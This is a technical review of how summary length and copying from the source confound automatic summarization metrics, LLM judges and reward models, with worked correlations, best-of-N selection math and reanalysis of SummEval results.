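# Output length and copying as confounds in summarization quality metrics

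## How summaries are scored, and how length and copying are measured

Automatic summarization uses a computer to shorten a text while keeping its main content. A summarization system is any model or procedure that does this, from a rule that returns the first three sentences of a news article to a large neural network, and each summary it produces is an output. Extractive systems copy passages from the source text, while abstractive systems express its content in new words. Many neural systems combine the two approaches, copying some words and generating others within one sentence.

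Researchers can ask people which of two systems is better, but human evaluation is slow. In *ROUGE* (2004), Lin estimated that even a simple manual evaluation at the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of shared tests of summarization systems, would take more than 3,000 hours of work. The field therefore relies on automatic metrics, programs that score each output, and validates them by comparing their scores with human ratings. But better systems have often also written longer summaries or copied more from the source, and a metric that responds to length or copying will then rank the systems correctly for the wrong reason. Length and copying are confounds in such a test because they affect the metric's score and correlate with quality in the test data, so the data alone cannot separate their effects from the effect of quality.

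### What people rate

Most of the evidence comes from one dataset of news articles, CNN/DailyMail. Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues adapted it from a question-answering corpus for *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016). The two news sites print a few bullet points with each story, and the researchers joined these in their original order to form a summary of several sentences. Each of these summaries serves as a reference, which is a human-written summary used as the standard of comparison. The dataset has 286,817 article-summary pairs for training, 13,368 for validation and 11,487 for testing. The training articles average 766 words and their summaries 53.

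*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected the summaries that 23 published systems had written for the test articles and had people rate those from 16 systems on 100 of the articles. Five crowd workers and three people with experience of writing about summarization scored each of these summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Relevance is the selection of important content, and raters were told to mark down redundant or excess material. Consistency, more commonly called faithfulness, means that the source supports everything the summary states. Coherence is how well the sentences build on one another across the whole summary. Fluency is the grammar and formatting of individual sentences. The same summary can score high on one quality and low on another. For example, a summary of a story about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover got full marks for consistency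 but 1.7 for fluency, because the system had repeated words and phrases.

The labels mean different things in different studies. In the human evaluation for *Newsroom* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018), a dataset of 1.3 million news summaries from 38 publishers, raters judged "relevance" by whether the details in the summary agree with the article. In *SummEval*'s terms, this is faithfulness.

Human ratings also vary with who gives them and how they are collected. In *SummEval*, the crowd workers' scores had almost no correlation with the experts' scores, and the researchers used the expert scores to test metrics. The experts' agreement with one another (Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect) was 0.41 after the first round. It rose to 0.71 after a second round, in which they revisited the scores they disagreed on and could see what the others had given. Some of that increase must come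 from the procedure itself.

Experts also rated the CNN/DailyMail references poorly, giving them 3.26 for coherence and 3.77 for relevance, compared with 4.16 and 4.14 for the first three sentences of the article. The references are made of bullets that were written to stand alone and do not read well when joined, and some contain links or teasers for other stories. A metric that compares outputs with these references is therefore measuring similarity to a rather poor summary.

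### Metrics that compare an output with a reference

ROUGE is the usual reference-based metric for summaries. It counts n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words, that the output shares with the reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. Let *M* be the number of matching n-grams, with each n-gram counted no more often than it occurs in both texts. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{M}{\text{n-grams in the reference}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{M}{\text{n-grams in the output}}$$

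$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Lin uses the reference "police killed the gunman". If a system writes "police killed the gunman on Monday near the river", all four reference words appear in the output, so ROUGE-1 recall is 4/4. Precision is 4/9, because only four of the nine output words count as matches, and F1 is 0.62. Recall cannot fall as words are added to an output, because the reference alone fixes the denominator and extra words can only add matches. Precision can fall, and F1 lies between precision and recall.

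ROUGE-L, another common variant, measures the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference is "police killed the gunman", the summaries "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score, because each shares one word pair with the reference. Their ROUGE-L scores are 0.75 and 0.5.

ROUGE counts only exact words, so a good paraphrase adds little to the score. Grusky and colleagues warn that ROUGE on its own is therefore biased against abstractive systems. The bias is likely to be worse where the references copy from the article, because an output that copies the same passage then matches the reference word for word.

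Embedding metrics were developed to address the paraphrase problem. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a word in its context, so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) matches each word of the reference to the most similar word in the output and averages these similarities to get recall. Precision is the average similarity between each output word and its closest match in the reference, and F1 combines the two as in ROUGE. The paper's motivating example is the reference "people like foreign cars", for which two older metrics score "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". The researchers tested BERTScore on machine translation and image captions, and summarization researchers adopted it later. Each extra word in the output gives the reference words another candidate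 to match, so BERTScore recall should respond to length much as ROUGE recall does. The parallel is not exact, because an added word also changes the embeddings of its neighbours.

### Metrics that need no reference

A reference-free metric scores an output using only the source text. Many of these metrics are designed to measure faithfulness, which word overlap with a reference measures poorly. *An Empirical Survey on Long Document Summarization* (2022) sorts them into two families. Question-answering metrics test whether questions about the summary's content have the same answers in the source. Entailment metrics classify each sentence or phrase of the summary as supported by the source or not.

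FactCC, introduced by Kryściński, McCann and colleagues in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), belongs to the entailment family. It is a language model that takes an article and one summary sentence and labels the sentence "consistent" or "inconsistent". The researchers had no large set of real errors to train it on, so they generated examples by applying rules that either paraphrased sentences from the source articles or corrupted their meaning. They labeled the unaltered and paraphrased sentences consistent and the corrupted ones inconsistent. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) notes that it is difficult to simulate every kind of error this way. The training data also matters for the question of copying, because some of the examples labeled consistent were verbatim source sentences.

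Reward models also score an output against its source without a reference, but they are trained on people's choices. Raters pick the best of several outputs for one source text, and training pushes the model to score the chosen output above the others. The score then serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, which shifts a system towards writing outputs that score well. Among the systems that Fabbri and colleagues collected, NeuralTD was trained using a reward function fitted to 2,500 human judgments, and a version of the language model GPT-2 was trained using human choices of the best of four outputs. If the raters prefer longer summaries, a reward model can learn that preference along with their sense of quality.

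A general-purpose language model can act as a judge with no such training. The evaluator gives it the source, one or two outputs and a written instruction, such as to rate relevance from 1 to 5, and the model returns a score or a choice. Only a test can show whether the score tracks the quality named in the instruction or the length of the text.

### Measuring how much a summary copies

Length is easy to count. Copying takes a definition, and the common one comes from Grusky and colleagues. Their procedure reads a summary from left to right. At each word it looks for the longest run, starting there, that also occurs in the source. If there is one, it marks the run as a copied fragment and jumps to the word after it; if there is none, it marks the word as new and moves on by one. Write |*f*| for the length of a fragment in words, |*S*| for the length of the summary and |*A*| for the length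 of the article. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f} |f|, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f} |f|^2, \qquad \text{compression} = \frac{|A|}{|S|}$$

Coverage is the share of the summary's words that lie in copied fragments. Density squares the fragment lengths before adding them, so that one long run counts for far more than the same words in pieces. The need for it is plain from two invented summaries of 20 words each:

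| Copied fragments | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 10 words and 5 single words | (10 + 5) / 20 = 0.75 | (100 + 5) / 20 = 5.25 |
| 15 single words | 15 / 20 = 0.75 | 15 / 20 = 0.75 |

Two 20-word summaries can have the same coverage even if one copies half its length from the article in a single piece and the other only uses the article's vocabulary. This difference matters for faithfulness because a writer can rearrange single words from an article into a claim the article never makes. If both summarize the same 400-word article, their compression is also the same, at 20.

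Coverage is a blunt measure of copying. It counts any summary word that occurs anywhere in the source, because a copied fragment can be a single word, and "the" and "of" occur in almost every article. Coverage is in effect the "source copy rate" that Nallapati and colleagues had reported two years earlier, the percentage of an output's words that appear in the source. On a dataset of news headlines, their systems already copied much more than people did, with rates of 75 to 80 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the human references.

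Coverage varies little across the systems in *SummEval*, from 0.94 to 1.00, while density ranges from 9 to 68. The rule that returns the first three sentences has a coverage of 0.98, even though it copies everything. The missing 0.02 is probably an artifact of how the programs split text into words. If so, coverage differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean very little.

A drawback of density is that it depends on summary length. A summary copied as one unbroken run has a density equal to its word count, so a 40-word summary scores 40 and an 80-word summary scores 80, even though both are entirely copied. When a system writes longer summaries and also has a higher density, some of the difference in density may be due to length.

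References also contain text copied from the source, and the amount varies by dataset. CNN/DailyMail had higher coverage and density than any other dataset or publisher that Grusky and colleagues compared. Scoring against its references therefore rewards copying more than scoring against most others would.

### From fixed length to free length

The DUC tests asked for summaries of a set length, from about 10 to about 400 words depending on the task, and ROUGE was developed under those rules. Lin defined ROUGE-N as recall. He defined ROUGE-L as a combined measure of precision and recall, but DUC set the weight on recall so high that only recall counted. This was reasonable while every system had the same word limit. Lin validated ROUGE on DUC 2002's 100-word summaries of single articles by comparing the average scores of 14 systems, and all 17 ROUGE variants correlated at 0.95 or more with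 human scores for content. Because those summaries were about equal in length, the correlations are not evidence of how ROUGE behaves when lengths differ.

According to Sun, Shapira and colleagues' *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?* (2019), neural systems began to write summaries of variable length in 2015. These systems produce one word at a time until they produce an end marker, and they learn when to stop from the training summaries. Nallapati and colleagues did not tune their headline systems for length, and the output averaged about 8 words, against 8.7 for the references. To compare the same systems on DUC data, they had to suppress the end marker and force exactly 30 words of output, because the official score was recall over the first 75 bytes.

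They also argued for scoring the full output with F1. Recall at a fixed length limit was hard to compare across datasets because the limits differed, and recall without a limit "unfairly favors longer summaries". F1 needs no limit and can penalize excess words through precision. According to Sun and colleagues, the rest of the neural literature adopted F1 without further discussion, though F1 can still reward length.

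A system could now score better or worse depending on the length of its output. *SummaRuNNer* (2016) notes that an extractive system that always returned its three top-scoring sentences favoured recall at the expense of precision, and suggests that adjusting the length might raise F1. For the *Newsroom* experiments, Grusky and colleagues tuned the maximum length of TextRank, an older extractive method, to get the best ROUGE-1 F1 on the training data. They tried values from 1 to 200 words and chose 50. The human summaries in that dataset average 27 words.

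Sun and colleagues cite earlier findings that people want summaries of different lengths depending on what they are looking for, which is a good reason to let length vary. But the old rules had kept length from confounding comparisons between systems, and letting it vary removed that control. *SummEval* put no limit on the length of the outputs it collected. Its summaries from RNES, an extractive system, average 100 words, and those from Bottom-Up, an abstractive one, average 57. Both the metrics and the human raters scored them at their original lengths.

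## Why a metric can rank systems correctly and still misjudge single summaries

The choice of which scores to correlate determines whether a test of a metric can separate length from quality. In the same set of scores and human ratings, a metric can rank systems exactly as people do, yet its rankings of several summaries of one article can have no correlation with theirs.

### Three correlations from one set of scores

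Let $F_{ijk}$ be the metric's score for the *k*-th output that system *i* writes for source text *j*, and let $H_{ijk}$ be the human rating of that output. A bar marks an average: $\bar F_i$ is the average over all outputs of system *i*, and $\bar F_{ij}$ is the average over that system's outputs for text *j* alone. Then

$$r_{\text{system}} = \operatorname*{corr}_{i}\left(\bar F_i,\ \bar H_i\right)$$

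$$r_{\text{pooled}} = \operatorname*{corr}_{i,j,k}\left(F_{ijk},\ H_{ijk}\right)$$

$$r_{\text{within}} = \operatorname*{corr}_{i,j,k}\left(F_{ijk}-\bar F_{ij},\ H_{ijk}-\bar H_{ij}\right)$$

Here corr is the Pearson correlation, and the letters under it show what counts as one data point. The system-level correlation has one data point per system, which gives 16 for the human ratings in *SummEval*. The pooled correlation treats every output as a data point, whichever system wrote it. The within-input correlation also uses single outputs, but it subtracts the average for the output's system and source text, leaving only the differences between alternative summaries of one text.

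Rated datasets usually hold one output per system and text, which makes the within-input correlation impossible to compute. Researchers who want to look below the system level therefore use substitutes. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes two. The "input-level" correlation takes one source text at a time, correlates scores and ratings across systems, and averages the results over texts. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) uses this correlation for summarization and calls it the summary-level correlation. The input-level correlation still compares different systems, so consistent differences between them still affect it. The "item-level" correlation takes one system at a time and correlates across texts. This removes differences between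 systems, but texts that are easy to summarize well and also tend to get long summaries will now push the correlation up.

### A metric that only counts words

In an invented example, four systems write summaries that average 40, 55, 70 and 85 words, and people give them average ratings of 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5. Within each system, length has a standard deviation of 10 words and the rating has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two are unrelated. For simplicity, the source texts are all alike, so this spread is entirely between alternative summaries of the same text. The metric only counts words.

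Its system-level correlation is 1.0, because each step of 15 words goes with a step of half a point. Its within-input correlation is 0 by construction. For the pooled correlation, the variance of length is 281.25 between systems plus 100 inside them, and the variance of the ratings is 0.3125 plus 0.25. The covariance of 9.375 comes entirely from the system averages. So

$$r_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{9.375}{\sqrt{381.25 \times 0.5625}} \approx 0.64$$

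The summary-level correlation can also be high for a metric that cannot tell a good summary from a bad one of the same length. It averages about 0.74 if lengths and ratings follow normal distributions and each system writes one summary per text.

Averaging produces the perfect score at the system level. The average of *n* outputs typically differs from the system's long-run average by the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$. With 100 articles, this is 1 word for length and 0.05 points for the rating, while neighbouring systems are 15 words and half a point apart. Averaging therefore removes almost all the random variation between summaries but keeps any consistent difference between systems, including length. Scoring more articles reduces the noise further but doesn't reduce the difference in length. Statisticians use the term ecological fallacy for the general mistake of treating a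 correlation between group averages as a correlation between individuals.

However, random error can also make a metric agree less with human ratings on single outputs than at the system level, so such a drop doesn't prove there is a confound. Suppose another metric returns the human rating plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Its scores still depend on quality, and the errors average out over a system's summaries.

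| | Word count | Rating plus random error |
|---|---|---|
| System-level correlation | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pooled correlation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Within-input correlation | 0 | 0.45 |

The pooled correlation is slightly higher for the word count. Only the within-input correlation shows that just one of the two metrics carries any information about single summaries.

Noise in the human ratings also lowers the correlation for single summaries, even when the metric is perfect. The first-round disagreement among *SummEval*'s experts suggests that this noise is not small.

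### Why more data does not help

*The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) treats comparing two systems as an estimation problem. The goal is to estimate which system people would rate higher on average if they could rate an unlimited number of outputs. Wei and Jia assume that a limited set of human ratings gives an unbiased estimate with high variance. A metric has low variance but some bias, an error that persists however many outputs it scores.

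A metric's rate of wrong pairwise rankings can be split into parts due to bias, the metric's own variance and noise in the human ratings. On the *SummEval* data, ROUGE-4, which counts shared runs of four words, disagreed with the human ranking on 29.6 per cent of system pairs. Bias accounted for 29.4 percentage points and variance for 0.8, while noise made a small negative contribution. BERTScore's error of 33.0 per cent was also nearly all bias. Scoring ten times as many articles would therefore leave almost all of these errors in place.

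Wei and Jia's main finding is that metrics can pick the better of two systems more reliably than a small number of human ratings can, because metrics have such low variance. In machine translation, BERTScore did as well as 600 human ratings per system. But a confound such as word count can have the same advantage. In the four-system example, with five summaries from each of two neighbouring systems, the average human rating picks the wrong system 5.7 per cent of the time, and the average word count does so 0.9 per cent of the time. Word count even has zero bias by Wei and Jia's definition, since with enough outputs it ranks every pair correctly. It does so only because the order of these four systems by average length happens to match their order by quality.

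Real metrics show a gap between the system and summary levels. Deutsch and colleagues report that ROUGE-1's correlation with the *SummEval* ratings is about 0.6 for systems and 0.3 for single summaries. In older work on other kinds of generated text, *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) reports that metrics were reasonable indicators for systems but unreliable for single sentences, and *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) also found low sentence-level correlations. Such gaps are compatible with a confound but do not establish one, as the noisy metric in the table shows.

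The system-level figures are also uncertain. When Deutsch and colleagues resampled both the systems and the articles, the 95 per cent interval for ROUGE-2's system-level rank correlation on the *SummEval* data ran from −0.09 to 0.84. By their calculation, this means ROUGE-2 could rank anywhere from 9 to 54 per cent of system pairs wrongly. Their simulations also indicate that the choice of systems adds more uncertainty than the choice of articles.

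Gao and colleagues compared 12 ways of correlating metrics with human judgments, using 32 metrics on six datasets. The pooled Pearson correlation was best at separating one metric from another, and it gave the most stable ranking of metrics when the researchers split the source texts into two random halves. System-level correlations did worst on both counts. These results favor the pooled correlation, but the stability test keeps the same systems in both halves. If the better systems write longer summaries in one half, they will very probably do so in the other, and a metric that counts words will correlate equally well with human judgments in both.

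### Choosing one output out of several

A developer can also use a metric for best-of-*N* selection, in which a system generates *N* outputs for one source text and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. All the outputs come from the same system, so differences between systems no longer matter, and the result depends on the within-input correlation.

How much quality improves follows from a short derivation. Suppose that, among the outputs for one text, metric score and quality are jointly normal: each follows a bell curve, and the average quality at any given score lies on a straight line. Writing μ for a mean, σ for a standard deviation and *r* for the within-input correlation, quality is then

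$$H = \mu_H + r\,\frac{\sigma_H}{\sigma_F}\,(F-\mu_F) + e$$

where the error *e* averages zero and is independent of the score. Choosing by score does not favour outputs with a high or a low *e*, so the error drops out on average. The highest of *N* scores lies on average $m_N$ standard deviations above the mean, where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of *N* standard normal numbers. Putting $m_N\sigma_F$ in place of $F-\mu_F$ gives

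$$\text{expected gain in quality} = r \times \sigma_H \times m_N$$

This is a special case of a result by the statisticians David and Galambos. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) applies their result to a search algorithm.

The next table applies the formula to the word-counting metric, using the standard deviations from the example. The last column covers the case where longer outputs from the same system are slightly worse, perhaps because the extra words are repetitive.

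| *N* | $m_N$ | Growth in length (words) | Change in rating, *r* = 0 | Change in rating, *r* = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 10 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 18 | 0 | −0.26 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 25 | 0 | −0.38 |

Choosing among 16 outputs by word count makes the summaries about 18 words longer, and quality either doesn't change or falls by a quarter of a point. When quality falls, word count still has a system-level correlation of 1.0 and a pooled correlation of 0.54. Choosing by the noisy metric that measured quality would raise the rating by 0.39, even though its pooled correlation is 0.60, lower than word count's 0.64.

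The formula also implies that a metric captures a fraction *r* of the gain that perfect selection would bring. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, provides data for checking this, though on chatbot answers and not on summaries. He took 5,000 user prompts with four candidate answers each and had the language model GPT-5 score every answer from 0 to 100. Across all answers, the scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels that came with the data. After he subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation was 0.27, and the answers that the judge scored highest captured 21 per cent of the possible gain. He then ran five other judges on 500 prompts:

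| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The last two columns agree closely, even though scores on a bounded scale are not exactly normal. The pooled and within-prompt figures differ for a different reason than in the four-system example. Most of the variance, 74 per cent for the main judge and 81 per cent for the labels, lay between prompts. Some prompts had low scores for every candidate, and the judge's scores matched the labels on which prompts these were but not on which answer was best.

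Two of the four candidates came from the same model under the same instructions, and the other two came from a larger model or used different instructions. Landesberg's within-prompt correlation therefore partly reflects differences between systems, though it is closer to a summary-level correlation. In his pilot with several answers from one model, the pooled correlation was 0.70, but selection captured only 2.2 per cent of the possible gain. The pilot had only 24 prompts and took its reference labels from another language model, so its exact figures deserve little weight.

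Coarse scores, like confounding, can make selection fail. The main judge in Landesberg's study used only about 20 different scores and gave the same score to two thirds of the pairs of similar answers, which left many choices to chance. When Landesberg showed the same judge both answers at once and asked which was better, selection achieved 61 per cent of the possible gain on the same pairs, up from 21 per cent. A judge can evidently detect differences that its numerical scores don't reflect.

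Only one part of his results involves length. He fitted corrections that map the judges' scores to the reference labels, and one version also used the length of the answer. On average, adding length raised the pooled correlation by 38 per cent, and it raised the share of the possible gain by 2.6 percentage points because length broke ties. But agreement with the labels on which of two answers is better fell by 3.7 points. A researcher who looked only at the pooled correlation would have concluded that adding length was a large improvement.

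### What a test of a reward model should report

The same problem is more serious for reward models, because training repeatedly uses their scores to prefer one output over another. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward model developers have paid too little attention to how metric researchers test metrics. He distinguishes system-level performance, which makes a leaderboard trustworthy, from segment-level performance, or how well a metric ranks individual pairs of outputs. Citing Wei and Jia, he notes that good performance at one level does not always mean good performance at the other, and concludes that a metric should be tested for its intended use.

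Direct preference optimization, a common training method, uses the difference in reward between a chosen and a rejected output as its signal. Gehrmann therefore wants tests of reward models to report agreement on single outputs and calibration, meaning whether the size of a score difference reflects a real difference in quality. Popular benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 report only how often the model scores the best output highest. He suggests this omission may be one reason benchmark results predict training success so poorly.

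He likens the benchmarks' accuracy figure to a system-level assessment, which seems a stretch, because picking the best of several outputs for one prompt already involves judging single outputs. The figure can still mislead if the outputs come from different systems. In the four-system example, the word count agrees with the human ratings on just under 70 per cent of pairs of outputs from neighbouring systems, but on only 50 per cent of pairs from the same system, which is no better than chance. Reporting agreement on single outputs is therefore an improvement only if some of the pairs come from the same system.

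Calibration does not always improve selection. When Landesberg recalibrated his judges with a function that never reverses the order of two scores, the pooled correlation rose by about 23 per cent on average, but the share of the possible gain from selection hardly changed. This is expected, because selection depends only on the order of the scores. Gehrmann's recommendation still holds for training that uses the size of score differences. For example, a reward model that gives a fixed bonus for ten extra words is badly calibrated whenever those words add nothing.

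He also points out that a measure can work well over the usual range of outputs and fail in the tail, where selection and training push them. The best-of-*N* formula assumes instead that the measure's relationship to quality stays linear as far as selection reaches. This is doubtful for length, because a few more words may add a missing fact, but a text that keeps getting longer eventually stops being a summary.

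### When a correlate is spurious

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, give a formal definition of the problem. Let *F* be a metric, *H* the human rating and *S* some attribute of a text, such as its length. Let $p_{\text{eval}}$ be the collection of outputs on which researchers normally test the metric, and $p_{\text{test}}$ a carefully constructed collection. The attribute *S* is a spurious correlate if it correlates with *H* in $p_{\text{eval}}$ but not in $p_{\text{test}}$. The metric is spuriously correlated with *S* if two conditions hold:

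1. *F* and *H* correlate highly in $p_{\text{eval}}$ but not in $p_{\text{test}}$.
2. *F* still correlates with *S* in $p_{\text{test}}$.

Their example is a test set for dialogue in which every reply is either professionally written or ungrammatical nonsense. A grammar checker would do very well on it without measuring the quality of a reply. Landesberg's data show a milder version of this effect. When he added answers from a deliberately unhelpful system to his comparison, the judge's pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, but its ability to choose between the similar answers did not change.

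The word count fits the definition. It correlates with the ratings at 0.64 in the mixture of four systems but not at all among one system's outputs for one text, and it is identical to length in both collections. The constructed collection has to let length vary, because if researchers cut every summary to the same number of words, they cannot check whether the metric still follows length.

The words "carefully constructed" are a problem because someone who wants to show that grammar is spurious could collect grammatical summaries that leave out the main point and ungrammatical ones that include it. Grammar would not correlate with overall quality in that collection, even though raters care about it. Any single part of quality will fail such a test if the collection sets it against another part, so the definition's value depends on how well the choice of collection is justified.

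Durmus and colleagues describe this problem for copying. They accept that summaries sharing more words with the source are more likely to be faithful, but call word overlap spurious because it cannot separate a faithful summary from an unfaithful one with the same overlap. Every imperfect indicator has this limitation, so it shows that overlap is an incomplete measure of faithfulness, not that the connection between them is an accident of the data. Their better evidence comes from comparing systems that are both abstractive and faithful, where density no longer ranked the systems by faithfulness.

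### Whether length and copying belong to quality

One can reasonably object to calling length and copying confounds. A 60-word summary has room for facts that a 30-word summary must leave out, so a rater who values content should prefer the longer one. A sentence copied whole from an article is almost always supported by the article. If raters are right to reward content and support, a good metric should too.

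Whether the objection succeeds depends on why the property is correlated with the ratings. The property may cause quality. There is a strong case that copying improves faithfulness, because replacing a garbled paraphrase with the original sentence removes the error. An exception is when a sentence such as "He was arrested on Friday" is copied to a place where "he" refers to someone else. The case is weaker for coverage than for density, because coverage also counts scattered single words. It also applies only to faithfulness, since a copy of the entire article is perfectly faithful but useless as a summary.

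Whether lengthening a summary improves it depends on the added content. Adding an important fact makes the summary better, while repeating something makes it less relevant under *SummEval*'s instructions to raters.

Alternatively, the property and quality may share a cause. A larger model with more training data might choose better content and also happen to write more. The correlation would then be real and would probably hold for the next model built the same way, so counting words would still be a passable way to rank such models, but making any one of them write more would not improve its summaries.

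Alternatively, the property may merely correlate with quality in the sample. With four systems, a property unrelated to quality has a 1 in 24 chance of ranking them correctly, so a researcher who examines a few dozen properties should expect to find one that does. Resampling the systems, as Deutsch and colleagues do, gives some protection against such coincidences, but none against a shared cause of both the property and quality, because that cause affects the resampled systems too.

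This suggests that the test collection in Durmus and colleagues' definition should change the property and keep everything else about the summary the same. If ratings still follow the property, it affects quality and is not spurious. If they do not, its correlation with quality came from a shared cause or from the sample. In practice, nobody can change only the length of a text, because experimenters have to choose which words to add.

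System averages can also overstate a property's real effect on quality. Suppose that, for the four systems, ten extra words do raise a summary's rating by 0.1 because they usually carry content. Length then explains 0.15 of the half-point difference between neighbouring systems, and something else explains the other 0.35. Best-of-16 selection by word count still adds about 18 words, which now raises the rating by 0.18. An estimate based on the system averages would have predicted a gain of 0.59.

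## What comparisons of existing systems show

The easiest check for a confound uses summaries that people have already rated. A researcher counts the words in each summary, or measures how much of it is copied from the source, and tests whether that number correlates with the ratings as strongly as the metric does. If word count does as well as a trained metric, the metric's correlation is weak evidence that it measures quality.

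### Density against two faithfulness metrics

Durmus and colleagues ran this check on the faithfulness ratings in *SummEval*. They tested two entailment metrics that had agreed with human judgments better than earlier ones. FactCC was trained on errors generated by rules. DAE (dependency arc entailment) breaks a summary into grammatical links, such as that between a verb and its subject, and checks whether the source supports each one.

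They compared both with density, which only measures the length of copied runs and needs no training. Across single summaries, density's rank correlation with the human ratings was about the same as DAE's and significantly higher than FactCC's. Both metrics also correlated more strongly with density than with the ratings they were supposed to predict:

| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with density |
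|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 |

The researchers conclude that the metrics may rely on copying. The table alone does not prove this, because density is an exact count while human ratings contain noise, which lowers every correlation with them. But the noise would have to be extreme to explain these figures. Suppose DAE and density are related only because both track true faithfulness. If the ratings had no noise, the correlation between DAE and density would be about 0.38 × 0.38, or 0.14. With noisy ratings it could be higher, but it would reach the observed 0.76 only if just 19 per cent of the variation in the ratings were real. For FactCC the share is 23 per cent. The experts' agreement of 0.71 in the second round is hard to reconcile with either share, so the two metrics evidently have something in common with density besides faithfulness.

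The same researchers found a similar pattern for length in chatbot replies. On one dataset, USL-H, a metric trained to score replies, correlated at 0.50 with human ratings and 0.51 with length. On a second dataset, the correlations were 0.32 with ratings and 0.36 with length, and on a third they were 0.09 and −0.21. So a metric's correlation with length can change sign from one dataset to another.

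### Holding density fixed

A partial correlation measures how closely two quantities agree after the part of each that a third quantity predicts has been taken out. Durmus and colleagues do not calculate it, but their figures allow a rough estimate. For a metric *F*, human ratings *H* and density *D*,

$$r_{FH\cdot D} = \frac{r_{FH} - r_{FD}\,r_{HD}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{FD}^2)(1-r_{HD}^2)}}$$

The paper gives density's correlation with the ratings only in a chart, where it is close to DAE's 0.38. With that value, the result for FactCC is

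$$\frac{0.36 - 0.59 \times 0.38}{\sqrt{(1-0.59^2)(1-0.38^2)}} \approx 0.18$$

and the same calculation gives 0.15 for DAE. The estimates depend somewhat on the value from the chart. If density's correlation were 0.35 or 0.41, FactCC would keep between 0.16 and 0.20, and DAE between 0.12 and 0.19. In each case about half or more of the metric's original correlation disappears.

DAE and density are also nearly interchangeable as predictors of the ratings. Each has a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings on its own, and 0.15 when the other is held fixed. The best weighted combination of the two would raise the correlation to only about 0.41.

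These partial correlations probably understate how well the metrics detect faithfulness. Copying a sentence usually makes a summary more faithful, so a metric that scores a copied sentence as supported is correct. Holding density fixed also removes the part of the correlation that comes from these correct scores. The 0.15 is best read as what DAE adds to a measure of copying that takes a few lines of code to compute.

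### Ranking systems that are both abstractive and faithful

Durmus and colleagues then asked whether the problem also affects comparisons between systems. They measured pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that a metric puts in the same order as the average human rating. They measured it for all 16 systems and again for a subgroup they call abstractive and faithful, whose systems have an average rating above 4.5 out of 5 and a density below 30. This subgroup included the best abstractive systems of the time.

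| Pairs compared | Density | DAE | FactCC | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 systems | 81.01% | 80.39% | 78.87% | 56.54% |
| Abstractive and faithful systems only | 40.45% | 37.88% | 38.26% | 26.60% |

Sixteen systems make 120 pairs, so density's lead over DAE is less than one pair. Density and the trained metrics are effectively tied over the whole set. In the subgroup, all of them do worse than chance. Durmus and colleagues attribute this to the subgroup's narrow range of density, which means that density no longer separates the systems and metrics that depend on it fail too.

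However, they chose the subgroup partly by human rating, which would lower the accuracy of any metric. In Fabbri and colleagues' published ratings, only nine abstractive systems average above 4.5, and all nine lie between 4.65 and 4.96. The standard deviation of the system averages is about 0.55 for all 16 systems and 0.12 for these nine. At least five of the nine are between 4.90 and 4.96. If the experts had given one of a system's 100 summaries a 2 instead of a 5, its average would have changed by 0.03, half of that range. The human ranking is therefore partly arbitrary, and a metric that ranks the systems differently may not be wrong.

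Other work confirms that summaries within a narrow range of scores are hard to rank, regardless of how much the systems copy. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, generated about 419 extractive summaries for each CNN/DailyMail test article and ranked them with six metrics. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. Between BERTScore and ROUGE-2, tau was 0.70 over all the summaries of an article. When the researchers split the summaries into thirds by average score, tau was 0.32 in the lowest third, 0.41 in the middle and 0.36 in the highest. The width of the range therefore mattered more than its level, whereas an earlier study by Peyrard had concluded that metrics disagree mainly about good summaries. Bhandari and colleagues compared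 metrics with one another and not with human judgments, but the likely reason for the disagreement applies to both comparisons, because summaries in a narrow range are alike and small errors decide their order.

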